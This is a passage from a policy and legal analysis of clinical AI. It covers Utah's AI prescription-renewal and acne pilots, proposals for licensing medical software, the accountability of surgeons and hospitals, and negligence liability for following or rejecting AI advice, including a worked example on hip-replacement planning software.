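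The state refused a day later. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. That was a fair answer for patients using the service in April, but it did not address the later stages, when a physician would see the renewal only after the pharmacy had it, or not at all.

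On 6 May, the state accepted part of the board's medical argument. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It adds that this information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's service is meant for. But it points out that doctors and pharmacists can have just as little information when they renew prescriptions. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own records.

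The expected-harm test compares a system with the care it replaces, so ordinary renewals are the right comparison. The memo also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Helping more people keep taking useful drugs could outweigh some bad renewals, but the state has yet to show that Doctronic does this. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit and had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

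The Office decided to encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment, but not to require either, reasoning that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, for which the memo describes kidney tests as relevant, and levothyroxine, which, as Nonalgorithmic points out, needs blood tests for safe use. The Office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service saying the company could not be liable for malpractice.

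### What the renewal figures show

During the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, also considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor overcautious.

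The company has publicly given a higher figure, 97% agreement with doctors, and reported no adverse events. In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's summary of the data lists 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

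The 91% and the 97% may both be accurate, since they could cover different months or different decisions. Neither figure shows how the service handles all its users, because the AI completed only about a quarter of requests. The others may have gone to a doctor, concerned a drug not on the list, or ended when the patient gave up. A high referral rate would be a sign of caution, whereas a high dropout rate would suggest that the service is hard to use.

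The absence of adverse events is weak evidence of safety. Even if Doctronic had followed up 600 patients and found no harm, by the rule of three the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 200. Some harms, such as slow kidney damage that nobody tested for, would also take longer than a few months to appear. The 13 flagged renewals are more informative. If they were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, two physicians found a safety problem in more than 2% of those completed renewals. Reviewers may have stopped the flagged renewals before any patient received the drug, but nobody could do that in the later stages.

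*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards, while Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls it "a flawed regulatory playbook". The safeguards worked in one respect, because reviewing every case first revealed problems while doctors could still correct them. The main flaw is who does the reviewing, since Doctronic's results came from its own physicians until the state recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check them.

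### Nolla Health and first-time prescriptions

Utah changed its approach for the next group of companies. Nolla Health met the medical board before the state approved its acne service, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, HealthDay reports. The service began on 5 October 2026 and covers eight creams and gels. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so mistakes should usually be minor. No clinician writes the prescriptions, but each carries a clinician's name. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

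Physicians check every prescription in advance only for the first 100 patients. After that, review becomes weekly and then falls to a monthly sample. According to Holland & Knight, for Nolla to move from one stage to the next, the AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", which are cases it must hand to a physician because the drug is unsuitable for the patient. A hard stop might be a pregnant patient who would otherwise get a drug that could harm the baby.

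These conditions are clearer than a promise of consistent safety, but 100 patients are too few to test them well. If physicians would disagree with the AI in 8% of cases in the long run, it would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first 100. The rule on hard stops is even easier to pass by luck. If only five of the 100 patients had one, software that missed 45% of hard stops would have a 5% chance of catching all five. The state could solve this cheaply by testing the software on several hundred invented patients with hard stops before it treated anyone.

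Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists will at first review. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also set up a network of independent evaluators, which addresses the biggest gap in the Doctronic pilot.

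In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, on Stanford Law School's website, health law professor Michelle Mello says most of the drugs Doctronic handles are low risk but warns of scope creep, in which approval of one use soon leads to many more. In nine months, Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it start them. Being able to start a drug does not by itself make a service riskier, though, since starting a cream that causes peeling is arguably safer than renewing a heart drug.

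### Objections to licensing software

Critics of licensing doubt that an examination can show whether software is fit to practise. When examiners pass a doctor, they rely on long experience of people to infer the abilities they did not test. A person who can explain how a hip joint works can almost certainly tell that a patient is in pain. The same inference is unsafe for a language model, which may do well on written cases and much worse when patients describe their own symptoms.

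The objection holds against a licence based only on an examination, but doctors must also complete supervised practice, because written tests miss so much. An examination for software can also be far longer than any person could sit, with thousands of cases, each worded in several ways. The cases would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them.

Licensing may also suit AI poorly because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a human practitioner stays roughly the same from one week to the next. Bressman and colleagues propose repeating the tests every year, which could leave a worse version in use for months. The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a copy of each version for two years, so that an investigator can replay the decision a patient received. But it exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language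 model, which is the most important part of many chatbots.

A licence could avoid most of this problem by naming the version and requiring a new examination before any replacement goes into use. Companies that rent their models would need a contract that guarantees them a fixed version. Software also has an advantage over a surgeon whose skills have declined, because a hospital can go back to an earlier version.

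The threat of losing a licence may also be a weaker deterrent for AI systems than for doctors, who may lose their careers. The developer still has something to lose, however, and suspension protects patients even when it deters nobody, because it can remove a faulty system from every clinic on the same day. The harder problem is that a developer could close and return with the same software under a new name. A public record of disciplinary action against AI systems would help, as would checks on a company's owners, which the Cicero bill requires for anyone with a stake of at least 10%.

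An AI system is harder to suspend once many people rely on it. If 200,000 patients renewed their heart drugs through one service, shutting it down could cause more harm than the fault that prompted the shutdown. The Cicero bill requires companies to plan for closure and transfer patients' data within 72 hours, but the data are of limited use if no doctor has time to see the patients. Regulators should cap the number of patients a system can treat based on how many doctors could take back if it closed, as well as how much evidence the company has.

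Conflict with federal law is the most serious objection in the United States. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the service is a medical device. The article notes that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, but the agency could change its position, and Utah can waive only its own rules.

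The Cicero bill relies on Doctronic's theory when it describes Class A services as professional care, not devices. Under the bill, a licence does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company could hold a valid Class A licence and still be selling an illegal device. The theory is especially weak for hip planning because federal law specifically keeps software that analyses medical images under the FDA's authority, so a hip planner would need a Class B licence.

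The best reply is Bressman and colleagues' division of labour, in which the FDA would test the product and states would decide where it may be used and with how much supervision, much as a state licenses surgeons without testing their implants. Some differences between states would remain. An opinion article in STAT News (2026) reports more than 250 bills on clinical AI in at least 47 states, so a company might pass one federal test and still face dozens of sets of conditions.

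### A licence for planning hip replacements

Software that drafts a hip surgery plan for a surgeon to check does not obviously need a licence. If a developer wanted its program to finalise plans without an on-screen review, a licence for that could draw on both proposals and on Utah's experience. The numbers below are only illustrative.

The program could plan only a first hip replacement for an adult with ordinary arthritis, and only after the patient and surgeon had decided to operate and chosen the surgical approach. It could set the implant sizes, the cup angles and the saw cut, using listed scanners and implants and staying within any limit on leg length the patient had agreed to. It would have to reject cases involving old implants, bone defects or severe deformities. The surgeon could still depart from the plan during the operation.

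An independent body would examine the program using scans that the developer had never seen, on which several specialists had separately marked the landmarks. At least 300 of these should be scans the program ought to refuse. If it refused them all, the examiners could be 95% confident that it would wrongly accept no more than about 1% of such scans.

During supervised practice, agreement with a surgeon is a poor measure of a hip-planning program, because two competent planners often choose implant sizes one step apart. The Utah Department of Commerce describes an arrangement with the company Legion that requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 prescription renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A good hip-planning program would fail that test, so regulators should instead count serious disagreements, such as a difference of more than one size or a centimetre of leg length.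 A surgeon would plan each hip without seeing the program's plan, and a second surgeon would judge the serious disagreements without knowing which plan was the program's.

It would take about 3,000 plans without a serious error to show that the serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000. One hospital that replaces 500 hips a year would need six years to reach that number, but ten such hospitals could reach it in about seven months. The licensing body should then wait for at least a year of follow-up, so that it can include late dislocations.

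Each hospital would also check the program on its own scanner before allowing its use, as it checks a surgeon's credentials before allowing them to operate there. The developer would repeat the examination every year and before releasing a new version. If the program produced even one plan for the wrong side of the body, it would be suspended everywhere until the developer had found the cause. Suspension is practical only if surgeons can still plan by hand, so the licence should require hospitals to keep them in practice.

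Few developers would go through all this to save surgeons so little time. The effort makes more sense for tasks such as renewing prescriptions or screening for eye disease, where some patients would otherwise get no care.

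## Professional accountability of surgeons and hospitals

Accountability means explaining a decision and facing professional consequences for it, which only people can do. Suspending a planning program's licence would stop it from planning more hip replacements, but a patient whose hip dislocated would still have no explanation of why the cup was at that angle. Accountability differs from liability, the legal duty to compensate someone who has been harmed, and either can exist without the other.

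If a surgeon approves a plan without reading it and the operation goes well, the patient has no injury and so no claim for damages, but a medical board could still ask the surgeon to justify the approval. Conversely, a surgeon who owns a clinic may have to pay compensation when a colleague employed there negligently misplaces a cup, even though the colleague made the decision that needs explaining.

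### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what an AI system does. Andreas Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* (2004), about machines that go on learning while in use, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to medicine, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
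2. A learning system's outputs depend on patterns it found in data, so its developer neither chose nor could predict a particular output.
3. The person using the system did not control or foresee that output either.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame or punish the system itself.
5. So when an output harms someone, nobody can fairly answer for it.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because he thinks a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines. If he is right, society will have to accept that no one can be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

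The third premise is false for a surgeon who sees the hip plan the day before the operation and can change it. The second is true only in a narrow sense. The developer could not have known that the program would misplace a landmark on this patient's pelvis, but did know that it would do so for some patients, and testing should have shown roughly how often. Responsibility does not normally require more foresight than that. A surgeon who skips handwashing cannot predict which patient will get an infection, but is still accountable for the infection.

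Before the plan existed, the developer decided how much testing was enough, the hospital chose the program and how much time to allow for reviewing its plans, and the surgeon decided to use it for this patient. If the hospital bought a planner that nobody had tested on hips with old implants and used it for such hips anyway, its managers bear much of the responsibility, even if the individual plans were unpredictable.

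A defender of the gap could reply that "we bought a program with a good record" does not answer the patient's question of why her cup was at that angle. This is a serious problem when a language model recommends an operation, because nobody may be able to reconstruct how it reached the recommendation. It is less serious for a hip planner, because staff can open the saved plan and see whether each landmark is on the bone. If everyone chose, tested and reviewed the program carefully and the hip dislocated anyway, the patient was unlucky, as some patients were before AI, but the hospital still owes her an account of what it checked.

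California already bars defendants from using a version of the gap argument. Under existing law, as summarised in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not determine which of them was at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

When several parties contribute to a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, a human operator who had little control may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

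One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, had to take over. These case studies show how blame can be misplaced, but they don't establish how often this happens.

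A hospital could easily make its surgeons appear solely responsible for errors that its own policies made harder to catch. Suppose it allows surgeons two minutes to review each AI-generated plan for a hip replacement. If it replaces 500 hips a year, 4% of the plans are wrong, and surgeons catch half of the errors, they will sign ten wrong plans a year. Each of those plans will have a surgeon's name on it but no record of the hospital's time limit.

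How much blame a surgeon deserves depends on whether they had the time, skill, information and authority to review the plan properly. A surgeon who had all of these and didn't review the plan deserves the blame. One who had only two minutes to review it deserves less, but still some, because they could have refused to approve plans under those conditions.

California's Assembly Bill 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends their own liability. They could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault.

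The bill would also have stopped employers from retaliating against staff for overriding or relying on an AI system. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, discussed the concern that this might shield employees from professional accountability and leave it all with the employer. Lawmakers then amended the bill to cover only retaliation "based solely" on the employee's choice, and to preserve the duty to meet the standard of care. Hospitals still opposed it, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* objects that a hospital could not have acted against a worker even when a patient was harmed.

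Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Both objections concern retaliation by employers, not the rule on superseding causes, which the legislature could pass separately.

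### What professional bodies ask of surgeons

Professional guidance still largely holds the surgeon responsible. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, describe the surgeon as the final decision-maker in the operating room. Their paper is on the website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). Mundy (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, an article for the British Orthopaedic Association, places responsibility on both the clinician and the organisation providing the care, because English law treats AI as a tool that cannot bear responsibility. Neither text is binding, and Mundy's is one surgeon's article, not the association's policy.

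In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) formally adopted the position that AI should assist physicians, not decide autonomously. Under the new policies, it will work with specialty societies and developers on standards for evidence, validation and explanation. The policies guide the AMA's lobbying and do not bind surgeons. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in keeping such decisions, although that does not make its position wrong.

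Ahpra, the agency that regulates health practitioners in Australia, issued guidance on AI in 2024. According to Mondaq's summary, practitioners must apply human judgement to AI outputs, tell patients that they use AI, and understand each tool's training, intended use and limitations. A separate government guide makes clinicians responsible for confirming that the records and results they act on are accurate. It also warns that software updates can gradually extend what a tool does.

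Surgeons' duty to understand a tool is reasonable only up to a point. A hip surgeon can learn which deformities the developer tested and how the planner tends to fail. But Hashimoto and colleagues accept that surgeons sometimes cannot judge the quality of the training data themselves. Guidance that holds surgeons accountable for what only a developer or hospital can find out would create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes.

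Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to earn a certificate for each AI tool, covering its known failures and when to override it. Hospitals could then easily check who had trained on a tool, but not who would catch its errors, since training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors. The certificate would be more convincing if surgeons had to find the faults in a set of test plans to earn it.

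### What a hospital has to answer for

A hospital controls how its staff use an AI system and can compare results across many patients, which an individual surgeon often cannot. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore want hospitals to vet AI systems before adopting them, train staff, audit performance and withdraw systems that do badly. In their proposal, a committee that includes patients would review each system, and one executive would oversee all the clinical AI in use. They also advise hospitals to examine the kinds of errors a system makes as well as the number.

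Before using a hip planner, a hospital could run it on stored scans of its own patients and have surgeons check every landmark. Once the planner was in use, the hospital could track how often surgeons change the planned cup size during surgery. If they normally change it in 35 of 100 hips, but in 50 of the first 100 after an update, a rise that large would happen by chance well under 1% of the time. The hospital would then need to find out whether the software, the scanner or the patients had changed.

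Many hospitals lack the staff for this work, so Hashimoto and colleagues suggest sharing it with specialty societies and insurers. Some hospitals have instead relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, according to a 2022 survey by California's attorney general cited in a California Legislature analysis.

Two California laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 give hospitals explicit duties. The lawyers Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude that hospitals and clinics, not just developers, will be accountable for AI used in patient care. One of the laws, AB 1979, requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs care (GovBuddy, 2026). It also bars hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licensed people.

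The word "ability" makes the law weaker than it may appear. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April draft required hospitals to ensure that professionals actually exercised their judgement when approving AI-based decisions, and that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI output. Under the final text, a hospital is not obviously in breach if a surgeon could have changed a plan but never read it. It might be in breach if it allowed surgeons only ten seconds per plan, because they cannot exercise much judgement in that time. The April wording would have protected patients better, but it would have been difficult to prove that a decision rested "solely" on AI.

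It is also unclear what the law will prohibit. According to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which draws on a Mercury News report, spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses' union behind it gave no example of a current use of AI that it would ban. Autonomous eye screening with IDx-DR could become a test case if a medical board decided that interpreting the images requires a licence.

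The second law concerns bias. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers must tell hospitals how they trained and evaluated any decision-support system with a foreseeable risk of biased impacts, meaning harm to someone based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Hospitals must monitor those systems and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. These duties would therefore not cover a hip planner that was equally inaccurate for everyone.

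The May 2026 committee version of Pennsylvania's *House Bill No. 1925* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2026) would have covered accuracy too. It would have required hospitals to review each clinical AI system's performance and outcomes at least quarterly, and barred them from penalising clinicians solely for disagreeing with the system. But it exempted "validated, static decision-support tools", and a developer might have argued that this exemption covered a hip planner whose network changes only with an update.

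The committee version set fines of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $10,000 for a knowing one, with a cap of $250,000 a year. Each failure to tell a patient about AI counted separately, so 50 negligent failures could reach the cap. A hospital that told none of its 500 hip patients might therefore pay nothing extra for the other 450.

The Pennsylvania Chamber argued in its *MEMO to Full House Oppose HB 1925* (2026) that the bill would duplicate existing rules and expose employers to overlapping penalties. LegiScan's *PA HB1925* (2026) records that the House amended the bill again and passed it by 144 votes to 59 on 30 September. It lists no action after the bill reached a Senate committee on 14 October. The legislative session ended on 30 November, according to ReadWrite's article on another bill, *Pennsylvania's sweepstakes casino ban dies without a hearing*. House Bill 1925 has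 therefore almost certainly lapsed, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### What to tell the patient

The Chestnut Hill Local's *PA moves on AI use in healthcare* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania patients have no legal right to know whether AI is used in their care, and that House Bill 1925 would have given them one. California's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients either, according to the Medical Board of California, although a separate state law requires notices on certain AI-generated messages about a patient's health. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that some states do require disclosure or consent.

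Mundy asks for more than these minimum rules. When AI materially influences treatment, he wants surgeons to explain their reasons for using it and its benefits, limits and risks. He cites *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, in which the UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that doctors must disclose risks a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. In one of his hypothetical cases, a patient learns only after complications that a semi-autonomous system played a large part in decisions during her operation, and says she would have refused it.

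Hashimoto and colleagues also recommend that surgeons tell patients how they and the system divide the work, how much training they have had with it, and what the alternatives are. But appointments are short, and surgeons do not usually explain how they choose an implant from an X-ray. A long explanation of the software could leave less time to discuss whether to operate at all, which is the more important question.

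A sensible test for what to tell patients is whether the information could change a reasonable patient's choice. For a hip plan that the surgeon checks, a few sentences may be enough. The surgeon could explain that a program proposed the implant sizes and angles, that these may change during surgery, and whether the developer tested the program on similar hips. The patient should also know about the extra radiation from the CT scan. If nobody will check the plan, the patient needs to know that in advance and have a real alternative. A general notice on the hospital's website is not enough.

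A patient who agrees to the use of AI does not become responsible for its errors, and may need a further explanation if something goes wrong. Mundy advises clinicians to review and document AI outputs. For a hip replacement, that means keeping the proposed plan and the surgeon's reasons for any change to it. If the hip later dislocated, the hospital could use that record and a second CT scan to tell the patient whether there was an error in the plan or in the placement of the cup.

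## Negligence: when following or rejecting AI advice is a fault

The hospital's record may show why the hip dislocated, but a negligence claim succeeds only if someone's carelessness injured the patient. A surgeon could be at fault for following a bad AI plan or for rejecting a good one. Courts have decided very few cases of either kind, so lawyers have to draw mostly on older rules and experiments with mock jurors.

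### What the patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence must prove four things. *Duty* means the defendant was legally obliged to take care of her, which is rarely in doubt for the surgeon who operated. *Breach* means the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. *Causation* means the breach produced the injury. *Damage* is the injury itself, such as the second operation.

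A patient suing for negligence has to show that breach and causation are more likely than not. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, Berz (2026) notes that claims often fail because the hospital knows far more than the patient about how staff made the decision.

Causation is a particular problem for hips, because well-placed ones dislocate too. Suppose 2% of hips dislocate with the cup at the right angle and 3% at the angle the software wrongly chose (both figures are invented). Two out of three dislocations at the wrong angle would then have happened anyway, so the error probably did not cause this one. If the second rate were 5%, the error would account for three dislocations in five, and the patient could succeed. In general, with a normal rate of *r*₀ and a raised rate of *r*₁, the share of injuries due to the error is

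$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

which is more than half only if the error more than doubles the risk. An English court considered a doubling test of this kind in a case about oral contraceptives. But Berz describes judges as reluctant to let figures about a population stand in for proof about one person. A CT scan that shows how far off this patient's cup is may persuade a court more.

### Custom or reasonableness

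English courts take the standard of care from two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because staff had neither given him relaxant drugs nor restrained him. He lost because doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions and a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what his doctors had done. *Bolitho* (1997) added that such an opinion must have a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports on a legal statement published that July and concludes that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI.

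American courts traditionally judged negligence by what doctors customarily do. Many now ask what a reasonable physician would do, which lets a jury find that a common practice is careless. Almost half the states had adopted the reasonableness test by 2009, according to a count cited in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 law review article by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau.

The choice of test could matter a great deal for surgical planning. If nearly every surgeon approved AI plans after a ten-second glance, a surgeon sued under a pure custom test could defend the glance by showing that colleagues did the same. Under a reasonableness test, a jury could decide that all of these surgeons were careless, and *Bolitho* gives English judges a similar power.

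### Four outcomes for one hip plan

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) gave the first well-known account of when a doctor who uses AI could be liable. It sorts cases by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. The doctor risks liability in two of the eight combinations, by rejecting a correct recommendation of standard care or by following an incorrect recommendation of nonstandard care. In the other six, either the patient is not harmed or the doctor gives standard care.

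On this view, doctors who follow standard care are safe from liability even when unusual advice from the AI would have saved the patient. In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley reports the conclusion that the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions doctors have already made, which minimises its value.

For a hip plan, it is simpler to start with four cases.

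| What the surgeon does | Who may be at fault if the patient is injured |
|---|---|
| Follows a right plan | Nobody, unless the surgeon carried it out badly |
| Follows a wrong plan | The surgeon, if a reasonable one would have noticed; the hospital, if it prevented a proper check; perhaps the developer |
| Rejects a right plan | The surgeon, if the replacement plan was unreasonable and caused the injury |
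| Rejects a wrong plan | Usually nobody, unless the replacement was also unreasonable |

Following a wrong plan is the hardest case to judge. Price and colleagues' grid works for drug doses because a doctor can see at once whether a dose is unusual. A hip plan with a misplaced landmark still displays a normal 40° angle, so it looks like standard care when it isn't. Whether the surgeon is at fault then depends on how carefully a reasonable surgeon would have checked the landmarks.

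*Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that British medical defence organisations do not regard a faulty tool as a defence. That is right if the surgeon should have caught the fault, but a surgeon who checked the plan properly and missed a three-millimetre error has not necessarily been negligent. Berz argues that following a system endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, will normally count as reasonable practice. The protection weakens if the clinician uses the system outside its intended scope or ignores evidence that contradicts it. For example, a surgeon who used a planner on a hip with an old implant, against the planner's instructions, would have little protection.

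Rejecting a correct AI plan is not negligent in itself. Competent surgeons often differ by one implant size, and a surgeon who chose a larger cup because the bone felt weak could probably defend that choice even if the software's size would have been better. The patient would also have to prove that the rejected plan would have prevented her injury. She has an advantage over a patient whose surgeon ignored a colleague's advice, because experts can open the saved plan or run the same version of the software on her old scan.

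If the surgeon rejects the software's wrong plan and substitutes another bad one, the patient's claim is about the substitute. The rejection adds nothing to her claim, because the software's plan would not have helped her.

Price and colleagues, quoted by HealthExec, predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for nonstandard care "well before" they held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors might already do both to some extent.

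### How mock jurors judge doctors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the grid on US adults. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers analyzed responses from 1,356 people after excluding about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

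Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts decide such claims without a lay jury and rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge.

| AI's advice and the physician's response (mean rating) | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
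|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the physician who rejected advice to give standard care. The physician in the bottom row gave the standard dose and should be safe from liability, according to Price and colleagues. More surprisingly, only the German adults rated this decision above accepting a dose five times as high, and that difference was not statistically significant.

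The pattern held in the US experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, who regard it as a successful replication, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The pressure on doctors to agree with AI may therefore be much weaker than the 2020 data suggested. Neither experiment included opposing experts, who would normally tell a jury what good practice was.

A group led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird at Brown University asked more directly about fault in a study published in NEJM AI in May 2025. In the study, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% judged against the radiologist when an AI system had flagged what the radiologist missed. Participants were more lenient if the AI had missed it too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal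 liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling participants how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect. That is sensible, because dismissing an alarm is not obviously careless if nine in ten are false. A hospital that measured its hip planner's errors would therefore have evidence to defend a surgeon who overrode it.

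The same group published a second experiment, with nearly 300 mock jurors, in Nature Health in March 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In both versions of the case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The radiologist either read the scan once, with the AI's result, or read it first without the AI and then again with it. Nearly 75% of jurors found a failure of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

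A hospital that made surgeons plan every hip operation twice, first on their own and then with the AI, might reduce its legal risk without making patients safer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians gained nothing overall by answering before the AI did.

These experiments also overstate the legal reason to defer to AI, because in all of them the patient has already been harmed. A surgeon deciding whether to follow an AI's plan also has to consider how likely harm is. Suppose that, after an injury, jurors would find against half of the surgeons who followed the plan and three-quarters of those who rejected it. If a doubtful plan carries a 10% chance of injury and the surgeon's alternative carries 5%, the chance of an injury and an adverse verdict is 5% for following the plan and 3.75% for rejecting it. With these invented verdict rates, rejecting the plan is legally safer whenever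 it cuts the chance of injury by more than a third.

### Whether the law could require AI

Froomkin and colleagues make a much stronger claim than Price and colleagues. They argue that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis, existing American law will require doctors and hospitals to use them, and that the same may later become true of treatment.

A leading precedent for finding negligence in a failure to use new technology concerns the T.J. Hooper, a tugboat that missed storm warnings in 1928 because it sailed without a working radio. Tugs did not customarily carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owner negligent, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts were also quick to expect doctors to X-ray suspected fractures. In 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington held an eye doctor negligent for not giving a patient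 under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test patients that young. Other courts did not follow that decision directly.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of the loss it would prevent and *L* the size of that loss. Suppose AI planning adds $200 to the cost of a hip replacement, and a repeat operation costs a patient $40,000 in money and suffering. If AI lowers the chance of a repeat operation from 2% to 1.8%, it saves an average of $80 per patient, and the hospital may reasonably do without it. If it lowers the chance to 1%, it saves $400, and refusing to use it begins to look negligent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real reduction for hip planning, so there is no good basis yet for a duty to use it. Breast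 screening is closer to that point because a large trial has shown that AI support finds more cancers.

Courts can also impose such duties too early. Froomkin and colleagues describe how early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that claim, but verdicts against doctors continued.

A duty to use better AI would change the incentives of doctors and hospitals. Froomkin and colleagues expect that a physician who overrode a system with a much better record would take "a terrible malpractice risk", even with good grounds for doing so in that case. Hospitals would need fewer specialists, leaving fewer people able to notice when the system was wrong. The data would also become less informative. If every surgeon followed software that set every hip cup at 40°, nobody would learn whether some patients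 do better at 45°.

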